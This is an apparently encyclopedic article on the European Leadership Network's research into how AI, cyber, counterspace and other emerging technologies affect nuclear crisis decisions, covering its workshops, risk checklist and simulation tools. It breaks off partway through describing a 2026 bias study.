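# The European Leadership Network's work on emerging technologies and nuclear risk

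## The European Leadership Network and the background to its technology work

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a think tank and membership network with staff in London and Berlin. Its members are past and present European politicians, military commanders, diplomats and business figures, and it focuses mainly on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Since 2020, some of its research has covered new military technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and hypersonic missiles, and how they could push a crisis between nuclear-armed states towards nuclear use. The ELN is separate from ELNET, a pro-Israel group that uses the same English name.

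### Origins, members and methods

*The European Leadership Network* (2011), a notice in the journal *Cadmus*, dates the network's founding to June 2010, while the network itself gives 2011. The most likely explanation is that the network began meeting before it was incorporated, since its entry in Endole's company database, *European Leadership Network*, gives an incorporation date of 8 February 2011.

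The network was originally called the European Leadership Network for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It grew out of a partnership between a cross-party group of British parliamentarians who favoured multilateral disarmament and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. US President Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague, which called for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons, inspired the founders, who wanted a stronger European voice in the debate that followed. Early members included Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, and George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO.

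Des Browne, who became Britain's defence secretary in 2006, co-founded the network and has chaired its board from the start. At the end of 2013 the ELN widened its remit from disarmament to European security in general. Its 2014 study of close encounters between Russian and Western forces drew press attention around the world. The study was about how two militaries might end up in a war that neither had chosen, and the later technology research starts from much the same concern.

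The ELN now has over 450 members, up from "over 300" in November 2023, when Alice Saltini, then its research coordinator, published *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023). Members, who are not employees, sign joint statements (68 of them backed one on nuclear non-proliferation in May 2015), join workshops and help the ELN gain access to governments. Some sit on the Executive Board, which sets strategy and helps to raise money, or on the Advisory Board, whose members offer "unique access to the decision-makers" the ELN wants to reach, according to the European Leadership Network's *People*.

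A much smaller paid staff does the research. According to the European Leadership Network's *Policy Fellow Role Profile* (2023), each policy fellow studies a subject, develops proposals from the results and promotes them through publications, events and the members' contacts. Sir Adam Thomson, a former British ambassador to NATO, wrote in *A personal note from the Director of the ELN* (2024) that income and staffing had tripled under him in the eight years to 2024. The network became a registered charity on 10 June 2024. Robert Ondrejcsák, previously Slovakia's ambassador in London and a state secretary in its defence ministry, succeeded Thomson in March 2025. Bekki Field, a former British diplomat, became deputy executive director that September.

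Much of the work happens in closed workshops and in track 2 dialogue, which means unofficial talks among experts and former officials rather than talks between governments. Confidentiality lets people with experience of nuclear planning speak more freely than they would in public. It also means readers of the resulting reports usually cannot tell who held which view or how many others agreed.

The ELN holds no formal policy positions, and its publications carry disclaimers to that effect. The opinions in Saltini's 2023 report, for instance, are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect the position" of the network or all its members. A proposal for a ban or a treaty in an ELN report is therefore its authors' own, rather than the agreed view of 450 former ministers and generals.

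### The technology programme and its funders

The ELN runs its technology research as a programme called *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies*. The programme's description focuses on what happens when AI, cyber tools and data systems become entangled with nuclear decision-making. Automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it) is a particular concern in the description, along with technical vulnerabilities and the shrinking time leaders would have to decide.

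The ELN's longest-running project is Nuclear and New Technologies, which began in 2020 and studies the combined effect of many technologies arriving at once. Later work includes the Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework, a 2024 risk checklist for governments, and reports on AI in nuclear command systems.

Julia Berghofer, who recently took over the technology portfolio, leads the programme. From 2020 to 2026, its policy fellow, Nikita Gryazin, coordinated the Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security, a sister network for people earlier in their careers. Two colleagues in other programmes work on overlapping questions. Rishi Paul, a co-author of the GSA Framework, heads Nuclear Deterrence and Risk Reduction. Oliver Meier, who heads Nuclear and Multilateral Disarmament, argued in June 2026 that governments cannot leave AI companies to police the nuclear dangers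 of their own products.

Several of the people behind the earlier studies have left or changed roles. Saltini, who wrote the main AI reports, has left the ELN. The network still lists Katarzyna Kubiak as the contact for Nuclear and New Technologies, although Berghofer now holds that portfolio. The current team may therefore not stand by everything in a report from 2021 or 2023.

Five outside bodies have paid for Nuclear and New Technologies, as the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* records:

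- the German Federal Foreign Office, which was also the ELN's partner in a closed workshop on arms control in March 2021
- the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy
- the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another American philanthropy
- the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers
- the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party and also helped to run sessions for younger experts

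The ELN credits all five with the project as a whole and gives no breakdown by study or amount. Partner organisations contributed in kind.

The AI research had separate backing. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported the project that led to Saltini's 2023 report. The European Union funded a shorter brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), which began as a paper for an EU-sponsored seminar.

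Some of these funders have a stake in the subject. The United States is one of the five nuclear powers whose attitudes the 2023 report compares. The EU paid for the 2025 brief, which recommends that the EU lead international talks on AI and nuclear risk. Browne, who chairs the ELN, is also vice-chair of NTI. RUSI's *Lord Des Browne* lists that post and an advisory role at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. These interests are not hidden, and they are not evidence that a funder or the chair altered a finding, but they are a reason to check the reports' recommendations against work with other funders.

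### Russia's "undesirable organisation" ruling

On 25 March 2025 the Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation declared the ELN's activities "undesirable" on Russian territory, in a notice headed *NATO-funded European Leadership Network has been declared undesirable*. The office accused the network of promoting NATO's expansion and an anti-Russian agenda, and of supporting crimes by "Ukrainian neo-Nazis". It also alleged that the younger leaders' network exists partly to gather information. The Russian human rights group OVD-Info confirms the date and the stated grounds in its register entry, *The European Leadership Network*.

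Parts of the notice are accurate. The ELN acknowledges money from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, and a NATO science programme has backed its research on cooperation between the alliance and Indo-Pacific countries. But the notice wrongly attributes the ELN's founding to "a former British diplomat"; Browne was a politician. The prosecutors offered little support for their gravest charges beyond the complaint that ELN publications describe Russia's war in Ukraine as aggression.

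The timing suggests a broad campaign more than a reaction to the ELN's writing on technology. Russia had listed the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) five days earlier, when, by DGAP's count, the register held 207 organisations. By October 2025 it held 269, according to the EU asylum agency's survey *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*. The law dates from 2015 and lets the Prosecutor General's Office list a foreign organisation that it considers a threat to Russia's constitutional order, defence or security.

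A listed organisation must stop operating in Russia. Russians who work for it, fund it or collaborate with it may face prosecution, and its leaders risk up to six years in prison, as The Brussels Times reported in *European liberal party ALDE classified as undesirable by Russia*. Ordinary participants usually get a fine for a first offence and can face criminal charges for a repeat offence. Human Rights Watch (2023) described an activist who was then serving four years for alleged involvement with an "undesirable" group.

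This is a practical problem for the ELN because some of its research depended on Russians taking part. For the 2023 AI project, it commissioned a survey of the Russian debate and brought experts from all five recognised nuclear powers to a workshop. A specialist living in Moscow would now take a serious legal risk by accepting such an invitation. Russians abroad can still contribute, but they are probably further from current official thinking, which is what the ELN most needs to understand. Its evidence on Russian views is therefore likely to become outdated.

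### The concepts behind the research

The ELN addresses many of its technology proposals to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which diplomats call the P5. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines the P5 as the five nuclear-weapon states that are also permanent members of the UN Security Council. Their status as nuclear-weapon states comes from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gives it only to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members of the treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and every member promises to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Governments review progress at periodic conferences, most recently in New York in 2026.

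India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. An agreement among the P5 would therefore leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, which have fought each other repeatedly.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and systems through which a state would detect a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. It has three jobs:

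1. **Warning.** Satellites look for the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon.
2. **Decision support.** Officers and computers judge whether the signals are real, brief the country's leader and set out the options.
3. **Transmitting orders.** If the leader decides to act, the system carries an authenticated order to missile crews, submarines and bombers.

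Outsiders can describe NC3 only approximately, as Saltini concedes, because each country's arrangements reflect its own forces and doctrine and governments keep most of the details secret. Saltini also observes that technology outside NC3 can influence a nuclear decision. An ordinary intelligence system could do so if it produced an inaccurate report of troop movements that reached the leader during a crisis.

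Time is short at every stage. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could take much less. Some states keep the option of launching on warning, or firing their own missiles before the incoming ones land. A leader deciding whether to do so would have only sensor data to rely on.

The data can be wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would not begin with only five missiles. He could not be sure until minutes later, when ground radars still showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. If the supposed missiles had been only a few minutes from their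 targets, the radar check might have come too late for anyone deciding whether to fire back.

Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. It depends heavily on confidence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If a government fears that an enemy could disable its warning systems or cut its links to its forces in the first hour of a war, it has a reason to fire early, and in peacetime to build more weapons as insurance. A new technology can undermine stability even if no one uses it, as long as the other side believes it works.

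ELN writers also worry about escalation that no government wants. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to widen the conflict. A state might, for example, disable a satellite to hamper an enemy's ground troops, unaware that the enemy also relies on it to detect nuclear launches. The enemy could mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody in authority chose, such as a software fault or an unauthorised launch.

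The two can overlap, since a false alarm is an accident but a launch in response to it would be deliberate. They still need different remedies. Better testing and independent sensors reduce accidents but do little in the satellite example, where every machine works as designed and one government misjudges how another will interpret its actions.

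## 2020 to 2022: How several technologies together affect nuclear decisions

When the ELN started its Nuclear and New Technologies project in 2020, experts had already written a great deal about how AI and cyber attacks each relate to nuclear weapons. They had written much less about a leader who faces both in the same crisis, along with a blinded satellite and a missile that is hard to track. The ELN calls this problem technological complexity, meaning the combined effects of several emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), which nobody can work out by studying each technology alone. EDTs are new or fast-changing technologies that planners expect to alter military power.

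### The case for studying technologies together

*Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (Roberts, 2021) reviewed the English-language research as groundwork for the project and confirmed the gap the ELN had identified. Brad Roberts directs a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. He found that most studies dealt with specific technologies and "only rarely" looked at how several interact, although a military planner has to cope with all of them at once.

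The 1983 false alarm shows why interactions could matter. If a cyber attack had disabled the ground radars that night, Petrov would have had nothing to check the satellites against. Someone who studied only satellite faults, or only cyber attacks on radars, would have counted on the other system as a backup.

In March 2021 Andrew Futter, a professor at the University of Leicester, published a study for European policymakers. *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (Futter 2021) covers hypersonic missiles, missile defence, AI, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations one at a time, an approach the ELN wanted to go beyond. Like the ELN, however, Futter warns against viewing the technologies in isolation, and he writes that their combined effects matter more than any single development. He also helped to develop the ELN project's bibliography.

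An advantage of his method is that he has to ask how new each danger is, and he often concludes that it is less new than people think. Studies of combined technologies are more likely to take the individual capabilities as given, and if one is overstated, every scenario that depends on it is overstated too.

### Four strands and their partners

Katarzyna Kubiak, then a senior policy fellow at the ELN, led the project. It had four strands, each with an outside partner.

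| Strand | Partner | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselining | Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore | Survey what experts had already written |
| 2. Big data analysis | Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm | Build scenarios from technology trends and discuss them with former officials |
| 3. Methodologies | Council on Strategic Risks | Develop methods to help leaders decide when many technologies interact |
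| 4. Mitigation and arms control | Arms Control Association | Propose ways to limit or regulate the technologies |

The baselining strand produced Roberts's review and an annotated bibliography of about 75 works, which Roberts (2021) introduced in *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War*. Both covered only English-language sources, and the ELN planned a similar study of Russian and Chinese writing.

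Roberts's review showed a shortage of research on combinations and, more seriously, disagreement among experts about the direction of many effects. Some argued that better sensors and targeting would make a first strike more tempting, while others expected better survivability to make it less so. Some thought that mixing nuclear and conventional systems would raise the risk of nuclear use, while others thought that a wider choice of non-nuclear responses would lower it. Roberts also complained that many authors treated the disruptive effect of a technology as "an input to, rather than an output of, analysis". That criticism could apply to the ELN's own project, which began by assuming that complexity was dangerous.

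### The 2021 workshops

*Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021) describes a pilot workshop that the ELN and the Oracle Partnership held over Zoom on 15 January 2021. Participants imagined advising the government of a nuclear-armed Western democracy after an attack by a nuclear-armed autocracy.

To supply the technology, Oracle searched patent databases and five years of web material about new products. It looked for trends in drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology, and for ways in which they might interact. The result was a deliberate worst case. In one version, events unfold as follows:

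1. An unknown group causes a satellite collision, and the chain reaction destroys much of the world's space capability. Nobody knows who is responsible. Armed forces go on alert.
2. Militaries launch untested autonomous drones to replace the lost sensors and communications. So much unfamiliar data arrives that leaders need AI to sort it.
3. Malware corrupts the AI. Drones that have lost contact with their operators switch to full autonomy, and may already be fighting each other.
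4. Leaders try to contact the enemy government, but deepfakes present them with several convincing versions of its leadership.

Some participants judged that the greatest danger was nuclear use through misinterpretation or miscalculation, probably during a conventional war, rather than a planned surprise strategic attack. Some also thought that shorter-range nuclear weapons would be harder to protect from the new technologies than strategic ones. The group strongly favoured keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes or approves each critical decision. But Kubiak and colleagues point out that unaided people cannot keep up with machines during events such as a cyber attack. The workshop report also recommends more resilient communication links between leaders.

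The most experienced participants were fairly calm, because they thought governments could deal with the problems once they had the political will. The editors were more alarmed, and compared the situation to a large truck, probably driverless, speeding towards people who think it is a bicycle.

The European Leadership Network says that 20 former senior nuclear practitioners, including NATO secretaries general, took part in the exercise, and that the process "validated assumptions" about complexity. But the workshop report lists nine "decision-makers" and nine organisers, none of them a former secretary general. The list may be incomplete, or the figure of 20 may include people from other sessions. Eight of the nine decision-makers came from NATO countries. They included a former supreme commander of the alliance's forces in Europe and a former Italian defence minister. The ninth, Andrey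 Kortunov, headed a Russian think tank.

The discussion is decent evidence of what experienced Western officials find plausible and what they would want in a crisis. It provides little evidence of how Chinese, Indian or Pakistani leaders would react. It also cannot show that complexity makes nuclear crises worse, because the designers wrote a scenario in which complexity overwhelms everyone and did not compare it with a simpler crisis.

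A second workshop, on 22 and 23 March 2021, focused on arms control. *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021) summarised it. According to the European Leadership Network, the paper's six recommendations include more regular talks on strategic stability between the United States and both Russia and China.

In September 2021 the ELN, Oracle and other partners held a session on similar questions with younger experts. The ELN's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021) lists the risks and remedies discussed there. Many match the older group's concerns, including false information, uncertainty about who launched an attack and the need for open lines of communication.

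The two groups differed mainly in emphasis. The younger experts paid more attention to bias and culture, public pressure at home, and the training of a more diverse group of decision-makers. They also warned against assuming that everyone wants to reduce risks. The older group treated the human in the loop as a safeguard, while the younger one worried that people might not know whether they were in the loop. This objection is useful because a person who approves a decision may not realise how far software has already narrowed the options. The differences between the groups could be due as much to who accepted the invitation as to age.

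### The Livermore study: five decisions and six factors

*Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) attempts to analyse combinations of technologies more systematically. All three researchers worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Jacek Durkalec had led the team behind the bibliography. The ELN published the study in February 2022. According to the laboratory's record, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for America's warheads, sponsored it.

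The study starts with a regional conventional war involving a nuclear-armed rival, which its authors consider the likeliest route to nuclear war. A leader in such a war might face five decisions, in rising order of severity:

1. **Signalling:** whether to make or answer nuclear threats, for example by putting forces on higher alert.
2. **First use:** whether to carry out a limited nuclear strike.
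3. **Response:** how to react to an enemy's limited nuclear strike.
4. **Larger attacks:** whether to expand the strikes, perhaps by using dozens of weapons against the enemy's homeland.
5. **All-out war:** whether to launch an attack that could involve hundreds of nuclear detonations.

At each point, Durkalec and colleagues ask how combinations of EDTs would affect six factors. Situational assessment, the ability to deliberate and the ability to manage forces make up the context of the decision. Strategic benefits, escalatory risks and operational constraints affect the choice between restraint and escalation. The technologies could push any of the six in either direction.

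| Factor | Better context, or a reason for restraint | Worse context, or a reason to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Situational assessment | Drones and satellites supply fresh data on enemy forces | False or conflicting data cause confusion |
| Ability to deliberate | Software helps to compare options | Fast weapons leave little time to consult |
| Ability to manage forces | Resilient satellites keep communications open | Cyber and anti-satellite attacks cut them |
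| Strategic benefits | Non-nuclear strikes could achieve the same goal | Better targeting makes a nuclear strike look more useful |
| Escalatory risks | The leader fears that a strike would spiral out of control | The leader feels confident of controlling what follows |
| Operational constraints | Strong missile defences would probably stop a limited strike | Hypersonic missiles and cyber attacks could get past the defences |

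Durkalec and colleagues put the same symbol, "+/-", in all thirty cells of their grid of five decisions and six factors. They acknowledge that each hypothesis about the technologies produced a counter-hypothesis. A government can therefore use the grid as a list of questions to ask about a particular crisis, but not to rank the dangers or decide which combination to deal with first.

The text explains more than the grid does about how the technologies' role changes as a war goes on. Early on, they matter mostly for the information they give a leader. After the first nuclear strikes, being able to control the remaining forces becomes more important. Some tools will also be gone by then, either destroyed by the enemy or used up because they only work once. A combination of technologies can also fail if one part is missing. For example, software that recommends options is of little use without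 working sensors.

### How the technologies shorten or confuse decisions

Durkalec and colleagues picked technologies that they expected to matter between 2025 and 2030. Four are central to their scenarios.

**Hypersonic weapons** are glide vehicles and cruise missiles that can manoeuvre and fly at five or more times the speed of sound. A defender may detect them late, which leaves less time to decide, and cannot be sure where they are heading, which confuses the decision. Futter explains that a country relying on ground radar may take longer to see a glide vehicle because it skims the upper atmosphere at an altitude of about 30 kilometres instead of arcing through space.

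He also gives reasons for doubt. Many ballistic missiles already reach hypersonic speeds, and glide vehicles slow down as they descend, which may make them easier for some defences to hit. The target cannot tell whether the warhead is nuclear, but this is also true of ballistic missiles. The ELN later left hypersonic weapons out of its risk checklist.

**Counterspace capabilities** disable, blind or destroy satellites, depriving a leader of information and communications. If the satellites also serve nuclear forces, the victim may misread the attack. Futter points out that an interceptor can reach low orbit in minutes but would need several hours to reach the highest satellites. Operators of the satellites that detect missile launches from geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, would therefore have considerable warning of an interceptor. Lasers, jamming and hacking need no such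 climb, so they are probably the more realistic way to cause sudden confusion.

**Cyber weapons** can cut communications or, arguably worse, falsify what a leader sees. An attacker usually has to break into a system well before using the access. Futter warns that if the victim discovers the intrusion during a crisis, it might look like the start of a pre-emptive attack. Cyber weapons are also poor tools for sending a warning, because revealing one gives the enemy a chance to block it.

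**AI** appears in the study mostly as a way to improve other systems. It can sort sensor data, suggest military options and help hackers find weaknesses. A leader may trust its output too much, partly because it looks objective and partly because even the designers may be unable to explain it. Or agencies might use different AI systems and get contradictory answers, leaving the leader unable to decide. The study calls machine learning "essentially a very powerful data analysis tool", a description that predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

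### The same technologies in escalation and restraint

One of the study's examples shows how actions could be more dangerous together than separately. A country holds a nuclear exercise to demonstrate resolve while carrying out cyber operations against its rival's NC3 systems and temporarily blinding some of the rival's satellites. The rival may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

Durkalec and colleagues use this example to illustrate escalatory risk at the signalling stage, but it can also be applied to the rest of the grid. The rival's situational assessment gets worse, since its satellites can no longer show whether the exercise is winding down. It has less time to deliberate because it fears a strike could be minutes away. It also doubts its ability to manage its forces, as it does not know how far the hackers have got.

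These doubts then affect the rival's choices. It could raise its alert level to show that it is not intimidated, and it could disperse its missiles and bombers before anyone can hit them. But the first country could see the dispersal and become alarmed in turn. If the crisis reaches a decision on first use, the rival may want to strike while it can still communicate with its weapons, or it might hold back if it no longer trusts those communications enough to carry out a limited strike.

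Nuclear exercises are familiar, and a government might attribute a single blinded satellite to a fault or an attempt to hide troop movements. All three events together look much more like preparation for war. This example is probably the study's best support for the ELN's argument that analysing each technology separately misses something. Even here, the authors say that misreading depends on how suspicious the two governments already are of each other.

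The same tools can also encourage restraint. A country that is losing a conventional war and considering a limited nuclear strike could instead use cyber attacks and satellite jamming to temporarily disrupt the enemy's command systems, including its NC3. That might avert defeat and warn the enemy of the consequences of fighting on, without any nuclear explosion.

The country that launches the cyber attacks would see them as the moderate option, but the enemy would have lost contact with some of its nuclear forces and might take the attacks for the start of a nuclear strike. Durkalec and colleagues recognise both the attacker's restraint and the enemy's possible panic, but give no method for judging which would have the stronger effect.

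### Politics and human judgement

The study's main qualification is that leaders "rarely make decisions based exclusively on technological factors" and that cultural, political and military aims will probably be more decisive. Fear, humiliation or a desire for revenge could also affect the decision. According to the study, political and military objectives would probably outweigh the available technology in a decision to expand a limited nuclear war.

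Roberts quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that countries go to war for political reasons and that accidental wars have been "more myth than reality". If Horowitz is right, the workshop participants were too worried about misinterpretation. The disagreement that Roberts found in 2021 is still unresolved. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, take the opposite view from Horowitz and argue that emerging technologies have undermined the assumptions of rationality and deterrence on which strategic stability rests.

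The founding claim still holds in a modest form. Combinations of technologies can have effects that a study of one technology would miss, and the nuclear exercise is a plausible example. But in 2021 Kubiak and colleagues made the much stronger claim that complexity creates far more uncertainty than Kennedy and Khrushchev faced in the Cuban missile crisis. The project's work up to 2022 does not establish that. The Livermore study does not show that the combined effects are large compared with those of politics, or that they usually make nuclear use more likely.

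The claim is also hard to test. Durkalec and colleagues concede that no analysis can fully anticipate how the technologies would affect a decision. They recommend that governments try out different combinations in war games and nuclear exercises, examine them in reviews of nuclear policy, and make critical systems more resilient. A state could do all of this without its rivals' agreement. Durkalec and colleagues also suggest that the P5 discuss the subject and include other nuclear-armed states.

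## 2023 to 2026: A risk checklist for governments and a simulation tool

From 2023 the ELN tried to turn its ideas about technological complexity into something a defence ministry could use. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for a second project with three parts: a checklist of risks and measures, a digital tool for simulating nuclear decisions, and a campaign to get governments to adopt the recommendations.

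### The Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework

The checklist started at a workshop on 28 and 29 November 2023. The European Leadership Network (ELN) had already picked six technologies: autonomous weapons and drones, counterspace capabilities, cyber weapons, AI, deepfakes and quantum technologies. It asked ten experts how these would together affect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The experts saw some benefits, such as better verification and more non-nuclear ways to respond to an attack. Their main conclusion on the first day was that the technologies would mostly affect leaders' grasp of what is happening, and would matter much less for the time available to decide. The ELN nevertheless still treats shrinking decision time as one of the main dangers.

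*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, July 2024) presents the GSA Framework, which covers the next five to ten years and sorts 15 risks into three levels.

| Level | Where the risk comes from | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-inherent | Flaws and limits of the technology | Malfunction; cyber attacks; too little computing power on the battlefield |
| Operational | The people and organisations using it | Automation bias and trust gaps; uncertain information; difficulty of attributing attacks; overreliance; lack of training |
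| Strategic | Effects on stability and the balance of power | Loss of trust between states; leaders' lack of understanding; premature deployment under geopolitical pressure; proliferation; private companies' control of key technology; machine autonomy that weakens deterrence; loss of situational awareness in a crisis |

A problem at one level can cause problems at the level above. For example, a deepfake that operators cannot recognise makes their information unreliable, and governments that cannot rely on their information trust each other less.

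For each risk, the framework offers guardrails, which are measures a state should take, and self-assessment questions for checking its own systems. The guardrails are meant mainly for discussion with the United States, Britain and France (the P3). The questions are for states less willing to make commitments.

Automation bias shows how the parts fit together. Bianco and Paul list it together with the opposite error, in which officers reject good advice because they cannot see how the machine arrived at it. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* pairs this risk with three guardrails:

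1. States should regularly evaluate NC3 systems "to identify instances of automation bias and trust gaps". The first matching question is how systematically they do so.
2. They should train operators to "interpret system outputs critically" and combine them with human judgement. The state then asks itself how "comprehensive and tailored" the training is and which topics it covers.
3. They should pledge to uphold ethical principles and the responsible use of AI and quantum technologies. Here the question is how "deeply ingrained" those principles are in decisions and procedures.

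A ministry could answer these questions with "very systematically" and "very comprehensive" and learn nothing. They would be more useful with a test attached, such as measuring the share of planted false alarms that operators catch. The framework's entries on overreliance and lack of training come closer to this. The first includes a question about whether a state has measurable indicators, and the second recommends simulation exercises and proficiency tests.

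Some of the strategic guardrails are more specific. States should never delegate launch authority to machines, and they should stop testing anti-satellite missiles that hit their targets directly, because the debris endangers early-warning satellites. They should also pledge not to attack an adversary's NC3. This pledge would rule out the restrained option in the Livermore study, in which a losing country disrupts enemy command systems instead of using a nuclear weapon. It would also be hard to apply to satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and the framework does not specify which of these would count as NC3.

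Bianco and Paul chose measures that states can take "independently and immediately" because negotiations can last years or decades, and in 2024 they saw little prospect of meaningful arms control. They do not want the framework to replace talks. The choice makes sense for dangers inside a state's own systems, since a government can test its software without Russia's agreement. It works less well for dangers that depend on what a rival believes, because an audit kept secret cannot reassure the rival. A few of the guardrails, such as a direct line between adversaries, also need the other side to take part.

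### Hypersonic weapons and quantum computers

Bianco and Paul give three reasons for leaving hypersonic weapons out of the framework:

- It is unclear whether the weapons will transform the strategic balance.
- Some ballistic missiles, such as the American Minuteman III and the Russian Sarmat, already reach hypersonic speeds, so the newer weapons continue an existing trend.
- Experts disagree about whether they add much to advanced ballistic and cruise missiles, which can already evade defences, manoeuvre and hit targets accurately.

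The only source cited for these points is one page of Futter's 2021 primer. The points are reasonable objections to hype about a single weapon, but they fit badly with a framework about combinations of technologies. If ground radars detected a glide vehicle late, a country with working infrared satellites would still have seen the rocket that launched it. If an anti-satellite or cyber attack had disabled those satellites, the late radar signal might be the first warning. A weapon that is a modest problem by itself would then become a serious one, which is the kind of effect the ELN says other studies miss.

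The November workshop only partly supports the exclusion. If decision time matters less than situational awareness, losing a few minutes is less worrying. But a missile that hides its destination reduces situational awareness, because it leaves leaders unsure what is under attack.

The first reason would arguably exclude quantum technologies too, since their military effects are at least as uncertain. A more likely explanation is that the six technologies were carried over from the Oracle Partnership's scenarios for the 2021 pilot workshop, which cover the same six, so the list existed before these arguments for it. Bianco and Paul invite states to add other risks, and a state that relies on ground radar should probably add this one.

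The framework's boldest technical claim is that quantum computers could operate "100 trillion times faster than conventional supercomputers". Bianco and Paul attribute the table containing this claim to the project's earlier phase. The number probably goes back to December 2020, when a Chinese team reported a speed-up of about that size on one specialised sampling task, chosen to suit their light-based machine, Jiuzhang. Quantum computers are not faster at everything, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly they could process radar data or compare military options.

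A later ELN brief, *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025), makes the narrower and sounder claim that quantum computing is a long-term threat to encryption. A sufficiently capable quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm to break widely used codes, and an enemy might then read or forge nuclear orders. The remedy is to switch to quantum-resistant encryption in time.

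The 2024 table also includes a warning about "neuro-linguistic programming" that intercepts and rewrites text. Neuro-linguistic programming is a self-help technique, and the intended term was presumably natural language processing, meaning software that handles human language. Most of the guardrails are still useful despite these mistakes, since testing, backups and training are sensible anyway. But the framework repeatedly lists quantum technologies next to AI as a source of malfunction and automation bias. A ministry that took this literally could spend time on quantum decision aids, which probably do not exist, and give too little attention to existing AI tools.

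### Digital twins

The second strand was meant to test whether the framework works. On 29 and 30 October 2024, the ELN held a workshop to try out two AI-driven prototypes that simulate nuclear decisions. Adarga, which sells AI software for defence and security, built one, and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University in Australia built the other. According to the *ELN workshop report* (2024), the experts praised the tools' potential, and the workshop supported the GSA measures. The report gives no measurements, so its evidence is the favourable opinion of invited experts.

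Pogrebna and colleagues describe the Australian prototype as a digital twin, a virtual model that exchanges data with the thing it represents. Manufacturers use such models to test changes before making them to real equipment. The brief proposes a similar system for nuclear command that would take in current intelligence, simulate attacks on NC3, trace how biases affect a decision and let officials practise their responses. A further layer of oversight would guard against misuse.

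The prototype was far more modest. Experts tested it between October 2024 and February 2025, and the brief describes its technology readiness as low. It covered cyber weapons, AI and deepfakes, half of the framework's list. It did not include counterspace weapons, so it could not reproduce the Livermore study's example of a nuclear exercise combined with hacking and blinded satellites. A later ELN workshop ran the tool on a fixed crisis scenario, which makes it sound more like a computerised war game than a digital twin.

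Validation is the deeper problem. Engineers can check a model of an engine against the real engine, but nobody can do this for a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, because there has never been one. Pogrebna and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data. They note that experts disagree about what counts as a nuclear crisis, and they consider the probability methods used in finance and public health unsuitable. But a digital twin is also limited by this shortage, because someone still has to decide how likely a simulated leader is to panic, and there are hardly any cases from which to estimate that.

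The brief suggests replaying real events, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the 1983 false alarm, and changing one variable at a time. This could expose assumptions and would be good training, but it would be a weak test of the model. Designers who know how a crisis ended can adjust their model until it ends the same way, and no one can check what would have happened if a variable had been different. The brief also wrongly blames the 1983 alarm on a misread radar instead of the satellites, so a simulation built on its account would remove the independent check that supported Petrov's judgement.

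Pogrebna and colleagues also warn that a state could use a twin with biased assumptions to justify a pre-emptive attack. They want the P5 to discuss responsible use and explore sharing relevant data. Sharing could be difficult, because the most useful twins would be accurate models of a country's command system, which would also reveal its weaknesses. Governments would therefore be least likely to share them. They say the models would need security as strong as that of NC3.

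### The 2026 study of human and machine bias

Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, used the prototype to study how people's biases interact with AI. The participants came from the ELN's network for younger leaders and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group worked through the same crisis three times:

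1. In the first round they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions, with no disruptive technologies.
2. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
3. The third kept the disruption and added automated warnings, drawn from the GSA Framework, at points where bias might enter. The warnings did not recommend a decision.

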